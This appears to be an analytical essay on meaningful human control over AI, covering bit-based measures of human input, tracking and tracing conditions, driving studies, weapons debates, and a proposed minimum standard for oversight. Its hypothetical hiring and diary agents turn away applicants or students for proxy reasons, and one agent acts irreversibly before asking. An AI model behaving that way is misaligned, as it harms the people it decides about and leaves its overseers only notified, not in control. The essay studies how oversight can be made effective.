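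In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 92.86 per cent on the measure and one request for creative writing scored 16.14 per cent. A second version of the method estimates the minimum human share from the finished text alone. This could help when someone won't disclose their prompts, as Jason Allen wouldn't, although the method doesn't yet work for pictures.

Xie and colleagues warn against equating information with creativity or originality. A user could supply all 300 bits in the example by telling the model to include a particular list of 90 random digits. She would score just as well by pasting in a stranger's poem for the model to polish, since the measure doesn't depend on who wrote the input. An original premise for a story may take only a dozen words and so account for a tiny share of a long text.

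The measure helps explain why the Copyright Office gives so little credit for selection. Choosing one image from 2,500 conveys at most about 11 bits, roughly as much as two or three random letters. But copyright doesn't depend on quantity alone. The Supreme Court refused to protect Rural's listings, even though a telephone directory contains a lot of information.

Bits are even less useful for measuring oversight. A decision to launch or cancel an air strike conveys at most one bit, while a prompt about a newsletter's layout may convey hundreds, but the air strike decision matters more because people's lives depend on it.

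The number of bits doesn't measure how good a reviewer is, either. Someone who always approves conveys no information, because everyone already knows her answer, so the measure can help detect that kind of nominal sign-off. But it can also rank a careless reviewer above a perfect one. Suppose 2 per cent of an online pharmacy's drafted replies are harmful. A perfect reviewer, who refuses exactly those, conveys an average of about 0.14 bits per draft, while one who tosses a coin conveys a full bit, the highest possible score. To rank them correctly, the pharmacy would have to measure how strongly each reviewer's decisions depend on whether the draft is harmful, which is much closer to a catch rate. It would also have to give extra weight to mistakes that could kill someone.

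### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a general account that doesn't rely on quantities. They build on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. For example, a man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs help but be unable to go out, so his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he recognises. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else implanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people and machines working together, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

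The first is **tracking**. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would have behaved differently if they had been different. One of their examples is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies well on its pictures, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A hiring agent could fail in the same way. If it rejected 40 applicants because their CVs were short, and all 40 also lacked the required licence, every rejection was right, but the agent failed to track the employer's reason and might reject the next qualified driver who writes a short CV.

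The second condition is **tracing**. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the agent's developers know that it marks down short CVs but think the customer is responsible for hiring decisions, while the manager accepts responsibility but believes the agent reads CVs like an experienced recruiter. The condition is not met, because no single person meets both requirements.

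Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control can work at a distance, through technology, rules and training. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. If a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon responds to her reasons and she is clearly to blame.

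For AI agents, it matters which reasons the system tracks. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that manages a research group leader's diary. It has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a full afternoon, but by the end of the week it has turned away a disproportionate number of students seeking supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. The agent responds to the immediate reasons but misses a broader one, the leader's commitment to teaching.

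The 40 rejections could have the same problem. Each may look defensible while together they exclude nearly everyone returning from parental leave. The manager would be unlikely to notice this at nine seconds a letter, but she might if she spent the same six minutes on a one-page summary of all 40 applicants. But reading the summary wouldn't amount to considering each applicant, which Article 22 requires.

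Baum and colleagues propose that the user set out in advance the agent's purposes, what it may do, the considerations it should weigh and when it must ask. She would then inspect what the agent did and revise these instructions. They admit that people could turn this into "oversight theatre", with documents and inspections that change nothing.

### Can anyone test it?

To make the account usable, *Meaningful human control* (2021) proposed four properties that developers can address in their designs. George, Suryana and colleagues used these properties in a driving simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026). Twenty-four drivers overtook traffic on a country road in a partly automated car that, without warning, steered towards a motorcyclist. The driver and the automation steered together in one mode, and in the other the driver took over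 by applying enough force to the wheel.

After each run, the drivers rated statements about whether they had enough control, felt responsible, and thought the car understood their intentions. They felt less understood when they and the automation pulled the wheel in different directions. George and colleagues treat this only as preliminary evidence for their method, because the drivers were few and similar to one another. The ratings also measure how much control people feel they have, and a driver might feel well in control of a car when she doesn't know that it hasn't detected a motorcyclist.

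*CARE Drive* (2026) tests tracking more directly, by checking whether an AI model's driving decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons. An employer could adapt this idea by giving the hiring agent the same application with and without the licence, and then with and without a year of parental leave. The licence should affect the result, but the leave shouldn't. The employer can run this test without access to the inside of the model, but someone has to decide which changes ought to matter.

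The same difficulty arises in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), which scores a car's possible paths by how well they fit people's reasons, such as obeying traffic law. The method's weights are adjustable, and people who disagree about how much a reason should count will set them differently.

### Too vague, or too demanding?

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) called the word "meaningful", as used in the weapons talks, "overly vague, far too contentious". Supporters partly agree. Roff and Moyes (2021) treat the word mainly as a sign that the concept needs further collective definition. The tracking and tracing conditions make the concept more precise but don't set a threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the context determines whose reasons count, which of those reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must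 respond to them. Two people can therefore accept both conditions and still disagree about whether the manager's agent meets them.

Baum and colleagues discuss another objection, from the philosopher Veluwenkamp, that some moral reasons apply to everyone. If an agent avoids unfair rejections because unfairness is wrong, it responds to a reason that the hiring manager shares with everybody else, so its behaviour doesn't show that she in particular was in control. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. A hiring manager owes applicants a fair hearing in a way that a passer-by doesn't. This answer works when one person has a clear role, but they leave cases with several people in charge for later work.

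Other critics think the standard demands too much. Nathan Wood argues that armies may permissibly use some weapons that select and engage targets without any human input or oversight at the time. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) prefers "command" to "control" because it takes control to mean an operator's direct oversight and power to intervene, which it says conflict with the advantages of autonomy. Both objections are to requiring a person at the moment of attack, which the 2018 account doesn't do.

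Tracing can still be hard to satisfy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to obey the law where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with it. If no general can judge all this, the weapon isn't under meaningful human control. That is a good reason to simplify the mission or improve the training before using the weapon, though an army that wants it will find this standard too strict.

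For someone who has lost a job opportunity, the account may require too little. Tracing requires only one suitable person, and that person could be an engineer who has never seen an application. A carefully designed agent could satisfy both conditions even if no human considered any of its decisions about applicants, and Article 22 exists to restrict such decisions.

### One threshold, a shared minimum or separate standards

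A single threshold would be easy to explain. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini say that states are interested in human control partly because people can understand the idea without technical knowledge. A single threshold would also stop a company from claiming copyright in a picture on the grounds that its employee created it, then claiming that the software acted alone if the picture defames someone.

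People who use AI often take the full blame for harmful outputs but have to share the credit for good ones with the system. Cao describes this difference as unfair, but it is often justified. Someone who publishes a defamatory text harms its victim by publishing it, whoever wrote it, but deserves credit for the writing only if they wrote it. A single threshold might remove the difference, because the same degree of control would bring both full blame and full credit.

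The strongest argument against a single threshold is that nobody could set it at a sensible level. If approving a finished output were enough, anyone could own an AI-generated picture just by selecting it. If people had to determine the contents, a radiologist who correctly rejected an AI system's report would have exercised no control until she wrote one herself. The consequences of mistakes also differ. Copyright law that is too strict can deprive an artist of income, while a weapons rule that is too lax can lead to deaths. A threshold that balances the risks well in one of these fields would probably be wrong for the other.

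Supporters of separate standards can point out that even one field contains several kinds of control. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can control military AI, because policies that rely on the general idea of human control are too vague to act on. With separate standards, however, people outside the field rarely know which one an organisation has met. A company can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a manager approved the decision, and the applicant may reasonably assume that the manager read the application.

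A shared minimum would address this problem, with stricter requirements above it where the stakes are higher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a good candidate. It says that approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the practical means to change the result. The paper doesn't require the reviewer to check every action, since limits on what a system may do can also support human control. The minimum could therefore apply both to a commander setting a drone's area and flight time and to a manager approving a letter.

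*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) quotes the more demanding definition by Sterz and colleagues, which also requires self-control and the right intentions. But intentions are hard to verify, so they work better as a goal for managers than as a legal minimum.

Organisations can check much of the rest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI that writes and tests software, pairs each condition for effective review with an indicator. An organisation can compare the time reviewers take with the time a competent reviewer needs, and measure how many planted faults they find without help. It can also compare how often they overrule the machine with how often the machine is wrong, although even an excellent reviewer would have nothing to overrule in a run of 40 sound rejections.

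The minimum also depends on timing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after taking an irreversible step is only notifying the person, who has no control over that step. The manager would have been in that position if the 40 letters had already gone out.

The shared minimum suits weapons, decisions about people and high-risk AI systems, because in all of them someone has to prevent harm to others. It doesn't suit copyright. An artist can make an original picture in ten minutes without understanding her software or being able to tell whether the result is any good. Copyright law has little reason to require more of her, because nobody relies on her to catch a mistake. The best arrangement is therefore a shared minimum for oversight and a separate test for authorship.

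If the agent chose whom to reject, the manager did not meet that minimum, at least in the time she spent. At three minutes per application, she could have read only two of the 40 in that time, and she would have had to hold the other 38 letters.
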